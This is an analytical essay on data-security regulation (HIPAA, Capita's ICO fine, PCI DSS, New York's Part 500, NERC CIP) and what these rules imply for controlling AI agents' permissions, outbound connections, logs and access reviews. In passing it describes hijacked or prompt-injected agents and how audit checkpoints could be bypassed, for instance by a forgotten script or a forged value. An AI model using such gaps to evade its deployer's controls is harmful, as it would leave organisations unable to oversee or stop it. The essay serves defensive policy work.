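OCR had not completed another audit by the 2024 review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches*. It had told Congress that it lacked the money to start any in 2022. Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume* reports that OCR told the inspector general it expected to resume audits around the end of 2024.

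OCR has relied more on penalties after a breach. In October 2024 it announced a $90,000 settlement with the Bryan County Ambulance Authority in Oklahoma, the first case in a campaign against missing risk analyses. In February 2025 it fined the glasses retailer Warby Parker $1.5 million after attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into the accounts of nearly 200,000 customers. OCR found that the company had not done a proper risk analysis or regularly reviewed its activity records. Such cases give other companies a reason to comply, but OCR usually finds the missing analysis only because patient data has already leaked.

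### Change Healthcare: one server without multi-factor login

Change Healthcare handles claims and payments between American healthcare providers, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to one of its remote-access portals. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress in May that the portal did not have multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The attackers moved through the network, copied data and launched ransomware nine days after they got in. The breach affected about 190 million people, more than half the US population. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) calls it the largest breach of protected health data in US history.

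HIPAA requires organisations to have procedures to verify that people seeking access are who they claim to be, but it leaves the method to them and does not mention multi-factor login. A specific rule would have been clearer, but Witty testified that UnitedHealth's own policy already required multi-factor login on internet-facing systems. UnitedHealth was still upgrading the older technology at Change Healthcare, which it had bought in 2022, and did not know why this server had been missed.

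A legal requirement for multi-factor login would therefore have repeated a rule the company already had. Someone also needed to list every server that accepted outside logins and test each one. An enforceable baseline could probably have helped most by requiring this check, which is dull and expensive. Tighter limits on movement inside the network would also have helped, since the attackers had nine days to explore it.

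An AI agent usually cannot use multi-factor login, because no one is present to read a code from a phone. It generally relies on a key or token, which a thief can copy. Legislators adapting a multi-factor requirement from health rules would need a different requirement for agents' accounts, such as keys that expire within minutes or work only from approved machines.

### Capita: a powerful account and a 58-hour delay

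Capita, a British outsourcing company, runs pension schemes and other services for organisations that hold data on millions of people. *Penalty Notice* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reconstructs a 2023 attack on Capita almost hour by hour.

At 07:52 on 22 March, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's monitoring raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later. By 12:21 the attacker had logged in with a domain administrator account, which has broad control over one section of a company's network. Capita's security team did not isolate the employee's computer until the evening of 24 March, about 58 hours after the attack began. The company's own target was one hour, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023* (2025). If Capita had met that target, it would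 have isolated the computer more than three hours before the attacker used the administrator account.

By the time the team acted, the attacker had installed software elsewhere in the network. Over the following week the attacker copied about 975 gigabytes of data, including passport scans, bank details and health information. The breach affected 6,656,037 people. On 31 March the attacker launched ransomware and reset the passwords of more than 59,000 accounts.

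The administrator account was a service account, meaning that it belonged to software rather than a person, and its name suggests that it ran backups. AI agents typically work through accounts of this kind, so this part of the case is the most relevant to them. Capita told the ICO that the account should never have accessed anything from an ordinary computer. The ICO found that Capita lacked adequate controls to prevent this, and thought it likely that the attacker had recovered the login from traces left on such a computer.

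A standard defence is to divide administrator accounts into tiers, so that an account with power over the most sensitive servers cannot log in to ordinary ones. Capita had no tiers, though penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report weaknesses, had warned about the problem in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. Capita ran 139 penetration tests in the year before the attack, but none on the systems the attacker reached, because these did not meet its criteria for testing.

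Capita reviewed its privileged accounts every quarter against its internal security standard, but the reviews still left a backup account with far more power than it should have had. An access review can only be as good as the standard it uses. If the head of accounts at the furniture manufacturer compared the invoice agent's permissions with a list that wrongly included "edit supplier register", the agent would pass every quarter.

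To decide what "appropriate" security meant for a company like Capita, the ICO looked to outside standards, including guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre and the Critical Security Controls, a widely used list from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. That list calls for a check of access rights at least once a year, and Microsoft's guidance recommends tiers for administrator accounts. So the flexible duty became fairly specific once the ICO applied it. Capita could have read the same guidance before the attack. It also had outside accreditation to ISO 27001, an international security standard, but this did not prevent the failure.

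The ICO fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million in October 2025. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches* notes that the calculation started at £58 million and that the ICO had provisionally proposed £45 million. Capita admitted the breaches and agreed not to appeal. The final fine was about £2.10 per person affected. That may be enough to get a board's attention, but the ICO imposed it two and a half years after the attack, and dated the weakness in Capita's account controls back to May 2018.

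### Do such rules reduce breaches?

It is hard to tell whether the HIPAA Security Rule has reduced breaches. Brooks Pierce's *OIG Recommends Changes to HIPAA Audit Program to Strengthen Data Protections* (2024) reports that health breaches affecting more than 500 records rose by 102% between 2018 and 2023. HIPAA's controls hardly changed in those years, while ransomware became a much bigger business. Breaches might have risen further without the rule, but researchers can't easily estimate how much further because HIPAA applies nationwide, which leaves no comparable group of American hospitals outside it.

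Laws that require companies to tell people about a breach offer a better natural experiment, because US states adopted them at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after adoption, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. However, many victims never report to the Commission, and the study measured identity theft rather than breaches. Some of the reduction could also have come from customers who froze their credit after a warning, rather than from better security. The laws also required companies to disclose breaches, which is quite different from requiring them to restrict access.

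Research on hospitals is more relevant and less encouraging. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, also from 2011, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses where hospitals used encryption. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption does not stop an employee who is allowed to read the data from misusing it, and staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is protected. But the study counted only losses that became public, and its data are from before ransomware became the main threat to hospitals.

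In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared health organisations that invested in security before a breach with those that invested afterwards. Early investment was associated with fewer later failures, but the benefit was smaller when organisations invested because of outside pressure rather than by choice. This could mean that organisations do the minimum when regulators force them. It could also mean that well-run organisations invest early and would have had fewer breaches anyway.

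None of the three studies tests a mandatory list of access controls backed by real inspections. But they give some reason to doubt that buying a required product or writing a required policy changes much by itself, as do the Change Healthcare and Capita cases.

### The proposal to make HIPAA specific

In January 2025, HHS proposed removing much of the flexibility in the HIPAA Security Rule. According to its fact sheet, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, the proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable controls and make nearly all of them mandatory. It would explicitly require encryption and multi-factor login, with limited exceptions. Organisations would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how patient data moves through it, scan for weaknesses every six months, and run a penetration test and a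 compliance audit every year.

For the four controls in the invoice example, the changes would look like this:

| | HIPAA now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limiting access to authorised people and programs is mandatory; procedures for granting access are addressable | The procedures become mandatory |
| Egress control | No specific duty | Organisations must divide their networks into segments and disable network ports in line with their risk analysis |
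| Audit log | Recording activity and reviewing the records are mandatory | These duties remain, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Access review | Addressable, with no set interval | Mandatory; some partners must hear within 24 hours when a worker's access changes or ends |

Even the proposed version has a gap in egress control because it does not limit outbound traffic to a list of approved destinations. Segmentation limits movement inside the network, and disabling a port blocks one kind of traffic, but an agent that can make ordinary web requests could still upload patient records to a stranger's website.

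The inventory and the yearly audit are more promising, since they could have revealed the server without multi-factor login at Change Healthcare. The new annual check on business associates would also require an expert's written analysis of their technical safeguards, which is harder to fake than a signed promise.

HHS argued in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) that its proposed rule mostly spelled out what organisations should already be doing. For example, most software now includes encryption, so few organisations could still call it unreasonable. HHS therefore saw no need to allow more than the standard 180 days to comply after the rule took effect.

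HHS's cost estimate fits awkwardly with that argument, because the bill should be much smaller if organisations already did most of this. Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027* gives HHS's figures as about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or roughly $33 billion in total. HHS calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. That isn't implausible, but existing research can't show whether the rule would achieve it.

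Many in the industry think HHS's estimates are far too low. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from a trade group for companies that make electronic health record software, reports more than 4,700 public comments. Commenters often singled out HHS's estimate that the yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The group calculated that compliance would take a single developer more than 12,700 hours, none of which HHS had counted. The group has an interest in a high figure because its members would have to do this work, but two hours for the audit is hard to defend for any organisation with more than a handful of computers.

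The group supports many of the controls in principle. It objects to the deadline and wants at least 18 months for the most complex requirements, since some equipment can't support multi-factor login and would have to be replaced. It also wants the rules to take a provider's size into account, because some small providers have no dedicated security staff. It warns that the proposal could cover an entire company even if only one part of it handles patient data.

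The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) raises a different problem. The proposed rule calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Such vague wording can keep a rule current as technology changes, but organisations then have to guess which standard an inspector will accept. Regulators writing a rule for AI agents would also have to choose between naming standards and leaving them open, and any standard they named would probably become outdated sooner.

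HHS had planned to finish the proposal in May 2026, but Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the government has reclassified it as a "long-term action" with a new target date of July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish at least part of the rule. In the meantime, the flexible version remains in force.

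Alder (2026) notes in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that HHS finalised changes to the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing them. At that pace, HHS would finalise the security changes in late 2030.

### HIPAA applied to a hospital's agents

Suppose a hospital runs an agent that answers insurers' questions about disputed bills. It reads the relevant patient records, drafts a reply and sends it through the insurer's website. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) matches the risks of such agents to the provisions of the current Security Rule. Maiti is an executive at Commure, a health technology company, and the paper draws on nine agents running at a company in that industry.

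The rule's access provision is the easiest to apply. It covers software programs, so the hospital must restrict the billing agent to authorised access, and could limit it to records related to an open dispute. For the risk that an agent returns too much patient data, Maiti cites the provision on audit controls, under which the hospital would log every record the agent opened. As with the invoice agent, the log would help only after the agent had acted.

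Other matches are looser. Maiti uses HIPAA's provision on transmission security to justify a list of approved outbound addresses, but that provision guards against unauthorised access to data in transit over a network. If the billing agent sent an encrypted file to a criminal's server, nobody would have intercepted it on the way. The hospital's general duty to analyse and reduce risks would be a better basis for the list. For prompt injection, Maiti cites the access provision and another on security training for the workforce, which also covers protection from malicious software. Training staff would do little to protect an agent that reads a hidden instruction.

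HIPAA could also apply to the model's developer. If the billing agent sends patient records to the developer's servers for processing, the developer is generally a business associate. It must then follow the Security Rule itself and sign a contract promising to protect the data, regardless of how much compute it used to train the model.

The health company running the nine agents had fallen far short of these duties. One agent had 12 access keys in a file that loaded whenever the machine's user logged in, and two had configuration files that any program on the same machine could read. An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems of this sort, and the company fixed them the same day. The auditor was an AI agent with access to all nine machines, which Maiti acknowledges makes it the most valuable target in the group. The company records the auditor's actions in logs that the auditor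 cannot change.

In Maiti's planned design, a separate program would hold the keys out of the agents' reach and add the right one to each approved request. An attacker who took over the billing agent could misuse its connections but could not steal its keys. Maiti matches the design's defences to 11 cases from an earlier study of agent failures and counts nine as directly covered, but the paper's table supports only eight. The other three are a partial defence, a problem outside the design's scope and a case of harmless cooperation between agents. Maiti does not report repeating the attacks against the finished design.

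As of March 2026, the company had begun to log outbound connections and filter the website names its agents could look up. The approved list of outbound addresses was still part of the planned design, so the company had not yet limited each agent to the addresses it needed, and HIPAA set no deadline for doing so.

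## Payment cards and New York's financial firms

Two of the security rules already in force come closest to the four controls in the invoice example. One is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies require of any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The other is 23 NYCRR 500, usually called Part 500, which New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) enforces on the banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other financial firms it licenses. Both name specific controls, whereas HIPAA and GDPR leave much more of the choice to the organisation.

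### What the card standard requires

PCI DSS covers the systems that handle card data and those connected to them, which may be only a small part of a company's systems. Suppose the furniture manufacturer opens an online shop and runs a second agent that refunds customers' cards. The standard would cover the refund agent's account and the machine it runs on, but the invoice agent could stay outside it.

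The standard requires the firm to limit outbound traffic from the card-data network to what is necessary and deny everything else. This is egress control, which neither HIPAA nor GDPR specifically requires. According to Wazuh's *PCI DSS V4.0 guide*, the firm must also have a business reason for every network service it permits and review its firewall settings at least every six months. What counts as "necessary" is a matter of judgement. If the refund agent looks up deliveries on 40 couriers' websites, the manufacturer could approve 40 addresses, or it could try to persuade its assessor that the agent needs access to the whole web.

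Least privilege applies to programs as well as people. Firms must give application and system accounts only the "least privileges necessary for the operability of the system or application", according to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard. Delinea's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance* interprets this rule as covering AI agents too, though Delinea sells software for managing such accounts.

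The rules on access reviews are weaker for program accounts than for user accounts. Firms must review user accounts at least once every six months, according to Microsoft's guide to the standard. For program accounts, each firm sets the interval through its own risk analysis, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 7.2.5.1*. Both rules became mandatory after 31 March 2025. The refund agent therefore falls under the weaker rule, even though its permissions will probably change more often than an accountant's.

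Firms must also keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis.

Version 4 of the standard lets a firm meet most requirements in its own way if it can show an assessor that its method achieves the stated objective. A manufacturer that gave the refund agent a new key for each refund, valid for five minutes, might meet the objective for program accounts better than one that reviewed a permanent key twice a year. This partly answers Coglianese and Crum's worry that fixed rules get in the way of better methods, although the assessor then has to judge whether the alternative works.

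### Enforcement by contract

The card industry enforces PCI DSS mainly through contracts. Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands require compliance from the banks that process card payments, and those banks require it from merchants. A merchant with more than six million transactions a year on one card network generally needs a yearly report from an approved assessor, while most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. The brands can charge penalties to the bank, which usually passes them on to the merchant, and a merchant that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* explains that the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, does not enforce compliance.

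Few shops could survive without card payments, so the threat of losing them is serious, and the card brands could impose it worldwide without waiting for any legislature. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be a clause in the contracts under which developers sell access to their models. But such a clause would share the weaknesses of private enforcement. Merchants choose and pay their own assessors, and the card brands seldom publish their penalties, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the brands punish lapses.

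### Controls that lapse between audits

Verizon, the American telecoms company, also assesses firms against the card standard. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* gives the share of firms that had every applicable control in place at an interim check, some months before the yearly assessment. Nearly all of these firms had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon also measures the average share of required controls that were missing.

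| Year | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Even in the best year, more than two in five firms had let at least one control lapse. The 2023 figure looks disastrous because the measure is very strict, and a firm fails if it lacks a single control. The average firm in 2023 lacked 4.5% of the required controls, or about 11 out of 250, down from 5.8% in 2016. Small lapses still became more common over that period, since far fewer firms had a perfect score in 2023.

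The recent samples are also small. Verizon's overall percentages are consistent with samples of about 34 firms in 2022 and 63 in 2023. The apparent collapse would then be from 11 of 34 firms to 9 of 63, and some of that could be chance. Verizon mentions the pandemic's effect on the 2021 and 2022 data and the extra work of moving to version 4 in 2023.

Firms maintained some controls better than others. In 2023, 87.3% of firms had every control for restricting access in place, but only 60.3% did for logging and 47.6% for regular security testing. Firms did particularly badly at keeping an inventory of their systems, missing 25.4% of the required controls, up from 11.4% a year earlier. Change Healthcare's forgotten server shows the danger of losing track of a system. A firm can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, and agents may be even easier to lose track of than servers, because an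 employee can connect one to a company account in an afternoon.

Passing a yearly assessment is therefore weak evidence of compliance during the rest of the year. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, quotes Verizon's 2015 warning that an assessment proves compliance only at that moment, and only for the sites and devices the assessor sampled. More frequent audits would help but are expensive. For an agent's permissions and network connections, it would be cheaper to have software compare the live settings with the approved list every night and alert someone when they differ. A baseline for agents should probably require this, since one new tool or permission can make last month's audit irrelevant.

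### Target and the charge of "checkbox" security

Critics of PCI DSS call it checkbox security, meaning that firms satisfy the list on the day of the assessment and then stop paying attention. Their best-known example is the American retailer Target, which assessors certified as compliant in September 2013. That November, attackers used a refrigeration contractor's stolen credentials to get into its network, then installed software on its tills that copied about 40 million card numbers. Target's security tools raised alerts, but its staff did not act on them in time.

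The standard already had rules that should have made this much harder. There was no reason for a refrigeration contractor to have access to the tills, or for the tills to send data to the attackers' servers. Either the assessors missed weaknesses in these controls, the controls changed after the assessment, or Target met the letter of the rules in a way that did not stop the attack. In each case, Target's customers could learn very little from the certificate about how well the network would hold up two months later.

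The standard's defenders reply that firms like Target were not actually compliant when attackers broke in. In 2017 Verizon said that, of the organisations whose card-data breaches it had investigated, none was fully compliant when it was breached. This is some evidence that compliance helps, because more than half the firms in the 2016 interim checks had every control in place. If compliance made no difference, investigators should have found at least a few compliant victims.

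But an investigator who already knows how the attackers got in will look harder than an assessor checking a sample, and will almost always find at least one missing control. Because the standard is so strict, its defenders can blame nearly any breach on non-compliance. Verizon also found that breached organisations did worse than others on 10 of the standard's 12 main requirements. This comparison is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a single failed control, though hindsight could still affect it. The controls probably reduce breaches when they are working, but a certificate is poor evidence that they are working.

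### New York's rule and its signed certificates

Part 500 dates from 2017. DFS strengthened it with an amendment that took effect on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard. The last of the new deadlines passed in November 2025, as Delinea's *PAM at the center of 23 NYCRR Part 500 compliance* (2026) notes. The regulation is less detailed than the card standard, but it covers a firm's whole business rather than one kind of data.

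| | PCI DSS version 4 | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access each person or program needs | Only the access a job needs; strict limits on the number and use of privileged accounts |
| Egress control | Only necessary outbound traffic from the card-data network | Web and email filters against malicious content, but no approved list of destinations |
| Audit log | Kept for 12 months | Kept for five years for records that reconstruct important transactions, and three years for those used to detect attacks |
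| Access review | Every six months for people; at an interval the firm chooses for programs | At least once a year |

A privileged account can do things ordinary users can't, such as create other accounts or change security settings. Part 500's definition includes service accounts, so an agent that manages a bank's servers would face the stricter limits. The largest firms must also use dedicated software to manage their privileged accounts. An agent that only pays invoices might not count as privileged, even though it can move money. C1's *NYDFS 23 NYCRR 500 and Least Privilege Access* describes the yearly review as a check that users have only the access their jobs require, which is hard to apply to an agent without a job description.

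Part 500 relies on an unusual form of self-attestation. By 15 April each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign. Big I New York, a trade association for insurance agents, explains that a certification must rest on enough data and documentation to demonstrate compliance. A firm that acknowledges failure must list the sections it did not comply with, describe the problem and, if it has not yet fixed the problem, give a timetable for doing so.

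The signature gives a chief executive a personal reason to ask for evidence. The acknowledgement lets an honest firm avoid filing a false certificate, but it also gives the regulator a list of the firm's violations, so some firms will be tempted to decide that their problems are not "material". JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* reports DFS's view that a firm can violate the rule and still certify material compliance, which gives firms some room to do this.

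DFS punishes firms for inadequate controls and certifications. In 2022 the vision insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million after an attacker got into a mailbox whose password nine employees shared. DFS found that EyeMed had not limited access properly and that its yearly certifications were improper. Order Express, a money transfer business, agreed to pay $250,000 for violations that DFS uncovered after a ransomware attack (Law360, *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*). In November 2026, Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million to settle allegations that they had reported incidents late and failed to protect customers' data (Appel, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*).

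In all three cases the penalty followed an incident, as in most HIPAA enforcement. A false certificate gives DFS another violation to punish, but it doesn't help DFS find the weak control before an attacker does. The companies were penalized, rather than the executives who signed the certificates.

### Old rules, new letters about AI

DFS has so far dealt with AI mostly by explaining how Part 500 already applies. Its October 2024 letter described risks such as deepfaked phone calls and the exposure of customers' data through AI tools, and recommended controls. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024) notes that DFS did not intend the letter to impose new requirements.

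DFS issued two more letters on 21 May 2026, one about frontier AI models and the other about periods of heightened threat. These do not create legal duties either, but they signal that DFS expects firms to take concrete steps, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The local news site Hoodline (2026) lists suggested measures including faster software patching, phishing-resistant logins, and more thorough backup checks. The letters mainly address criminals using powerful models against banks, rather than a bank's own agents going wrong.

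DFS also treats the launch of a powerful model as an event that can require firms to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. This adds a loose capability trigger to a baseline. The controls always apply, and when attackers' models become much more capable, every firm is prompted to check whether its controls are still enough. DFS is well placed to connect the two approaches because the amended RAISE Act also gives it rulemaking and oversight powers over large frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) explains.

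Other financial regulators disagree about how to handle agents. In April 2026, the main federal bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models, but explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. By contrast, FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, treated agents as a separate subject for the first time in its 2026 oversight report and told firms to consider guardrails that restrict what agents can do.

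### An unused permission as an audit finding

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes what happened when auditors applied ordinary access rules to agents at an American consumer lender. The agents carried out "know your customer" checks, which confirm an applicant's identity. One agent coordinated four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit records and worked out which further checks the lender's policies required. The old process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two or three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

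The agents worked through service accounts with far more permissions than any one case needed. Reviewers found permissions that no job role justified, and this counted as a control failure even though nobody had misused them. Evidence of good behavior would not satisfy the auditors, so the lender had to show that the agents could not have gone beyond their task.

The lender's access reviews are the best evidence so far that such reviews can catch an agent's excess permissions before they cause harm. Reviewers looked for a reason for each permission and couldn't find one for the excess ones. The lender did the reviews to comply with a federal data-security rule for financial firms and a private audit standard called SOC 2, rather than Part 500, but reviewers under Part 500 should ask the same question. Capita's quarterly reviews missed a similar problem because the company compared accounts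 with its own inadequate standard.

The engineers fell back on broad production accounts partly because the lender's identity system, the software that decides which accounts can use which systems, had no process for limiting a credential to a single task. The system tied access to jobs. An employee who becomes a credit analyst gets a credit analyst's permissions and keeps them for years, and a service account usually gets everything its application might ever need. An agent's task is much narrower and shorter. It may require access to one applicant's credit record, and only until the case closes.

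The lender's logs recorded the agents' calls to its tools, but auditors could not reliably match those calls to individual applicants. Delegation also made decisions harder to trace. If the coordinating agent asked a second agent to fetch a document, and that document led to a rejection, auditors might not be able to tell from the log which agent's work had decided the case. American lenders must give rejected applicants accurate reasons, so these gaps in the logs were a legal problem as well as a security one.

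The team solved this by putting a checkpoint between the agents and their tools. Every request had to include its case number, and the checkpoint compared each request with the agent's permissions before passing it on. Auditors could then retrieve every call in a case using only the case number. The team had to modify and retest every existing tool, because none had been built to accept a case number. A baseline that required this kind of log would take far less work to meet for new tools than for old ones.

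Guda and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their audit check passes a case if and only if the case meets five conditions. One condition is that the agent used only tools permitted for its work. The proof assumes that every call goes through the checkpoint and that the list of permissions is correct, so the check would miss a forgotten script that contacts a tool directly. It would also miss an agent that used a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. The check can catch a prompt injection only if the attack pushes a decision away from the lender's policy, so it would miss a forged value that leads to a decision the policy would allow.

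All this evidence concerns one unnamed lender, whose records are confidential, and comes from people who worked on the system. They do not report how many excess permissions the reviewers found or whether security incidents fell afterwards, but they are fairly open about what went wrong. At one point the lender dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept requiring it because the new policy was still awaiting human approval. Internal auditors noticed the problem after the system's own monitoring failed to detect it.

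The lender required two-factor authentication, a stricter control with a larger drawback. In practice, applicants needed both a working phone number and a working email address. About one in nine legitimate applicants had only one of these and could not get through the automated process. The lender considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much.

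## The North American electricity grid and US pipelines

Regulators of health data and of New York's financial firms usually discover a weak security control after an attacker has exploited it. Electricity companies in the United States and most of Canada must meet a security baseline, and they are inspected regularly and can be fined heavily even when nothing has gone wrong. American pipeline companies had only voluntary guidance until 2021, when a ransomware attack led one of them to shut down a major fuel pipeline.

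### Who writes and enforces the grid's rules

In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overgrown trees and a software fault caused it, not hackers, but two years later Congress provided for mandatory grid reliability standards, including cybersecurity standards. The security rules are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

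The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the grid's standards. Its drafting teams come mostly from the industry, and the companies that will have to follow a standard vote on it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself.

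About 1,636 US organisations must comply, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). NERC and its regional partners enforce the standards, and FERC can also enforce them independently. NERC's *CIP-007-6*, one of the standards, lists the ways of checking compliance, including audits, spot checks, investigations and companies' own reports. Companies must keep evidence of compliance for three years. The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

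### What the standards require

CIP relies on an "electronic security perimeter", a boundary around the computers that run grid equipment. NERC's *CIP-005-8*, a revised standard due to take effect in 2028, requires companies to block all network traffic across this boundary except what they need, and to write down the reason for whatever they allow. The current version already requires this for inbound and outbound traffic. Under such a rule, the furniture manufacturer would write down a reason for each of the invoice agent's approved connections. An auditor could compare the list with the firewall's settings in a few minutes.

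People who connect from outside must go through a separate server and use multi-factor login, which Change Healthcare's portal lacked. NERC defines this access as being by a person, so the rule would not cover an AI agent. Another provision would cover an agent run by a vendor, because it requires the electricity company to be able to see and cut off every active remote connection from a vendor, including connections between two programs. The company could then disconnect the agent without relying on the vendor or the model.

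NERC's *CIP-004-7* requires companies to grant access according to need, though they decide what is needed. They must remove a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours. They must also check every quarter that each person with access has an authorisation on record, and at least every 15 months that each account's permissions are correct and necessary. The quarterly check would miss the invoice agent's forgotten permission if an engineer had properly authorised it during the pilot. The 15-month check should catch it, but perhaps more than a year late. Much of the standard also assumes that whoever has access is human, since it requires security training and a seven-year criminal record check.

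The logging rule is fairly weak. Companies must record successful and failed logins and any malicious software they detect, and the most important sites must keep these logs for at least 90 days. Such a log would show when an agent had connected to a control system, but not which switches it had opened. Ninety days is also short. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

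Several of the revised provisions apply only "per system capability", so a company doesn't have to meet them where its equipment can't. FERC raised concerns about this exception in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) because companies would decide for themselves when it applies. The same wording in a baseline for agents would reward developers for selling products that can't keep proper logs, since their customers would be exempt from keeping them.

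### Monitoring inside the network

Perimeter defences do little to stop an attacker who is already inside, as Capita found. Until recently, CIP did not require companies to monitor traffic inside the perimeter, where they trusted vendors and employees with authorised access. FERC cites an estimate from the US standards agency NIST that more than 75% of network traffic now passes between servers, where perimeter defences do not detect it.

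The new standard, CIP-015-1, requires companies to monitor this traffic for unusual activity, evaluate what they find, and protect the relevant data from deletion or alteration. To recognize unusual activity, a company first has to record what normal traffic looks like. This should be easier for grid equipment, which tends to repeat the same few messages, than for many AI agents. An invoice agent is fairly predictable, but a coding agent might contact different systems every day, and its ordinary work could set off constant alarms.

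FERC approved the standard in June 2025 but found it too narrow because it left out systems outside the perimeter that control access to it, such as the servers that check passwords. Industry associations objected to extending the standard, arguing that the work would strain budgets and staff and overwhelm analysts with false alarms. They asked for a feasibility study first. FERC refused, partly because two of the three incidents in NERC's 2024 report were attempts to break into these access-control systems.

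FERC had the better argument, because someone who controls the server that checks passwords can enter the perimeter as a trusted user. An agent baseline would likewise need to protect the program that issues agents' credentials at least as well as it protects the most powerful agent that uses the program.

### Sorting systems by what they could damage

Companies do not have to apply all these controls everywhere. Under a version of the standards that FERC approved in 2013, they sort their systems by the effect each could have on the grid. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, explains that major control centres are high impact. Other large control centres, substations and generators are medium impact, and everything else, which includes a great many sites, is low impact. For a power station, the main dividing line between medium and low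 is 1,500 megawatts, somewhat more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

NERC's definitions cover a computer if its loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and a company can't assume that backup equipment would prevent the harm. Like a compute threshold, this test is a trigger, but it depends on what a system could damage rather than how advanced it is. Some proposed rules for agents use tiers, as NERC's do. A similar test for agents would depend on what an agent could do with its access before anyone was likely to stop it, and the deployer could not assume that the model would behave well.

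| Tier | The worst an agent could do before anyone stopped it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stop an essential service or take over many organisations' systems | An agent that can switch grid equipment; one with administrator rights over a hospital's network |
| Medium | Cause one organisation a serious loss or expose many people's data | The invoice agent with permission to edit the supplier register; an agent that can read all of a hospital's patient records |
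| Low | Cause a loss that the organisation can absorb or reverse | The invoice agent without that permission; an agent that drafts letters for a person to send |

The invoice agent appears twice because one permission changes the answer. Suppose the manufacturer owes €600,000 on open purchase orders, each under the €10,000 limit. A hijacked agent that can't edit the register could pay that money only to known suppliers, who would probably return most of it. If it could also change their bank details, it could send the full €600,000 to a fraudster within minutes. Using a newer model would not change the possible loss in either case.

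Such tiers would also give deployers a useful incentive. To qualify for the low tier, a manufacturer might remove the agent's permission to edit the register, which would make theft much harder. A developer that trains a model just below a compute threshold, by contrast, may not make it any safer.

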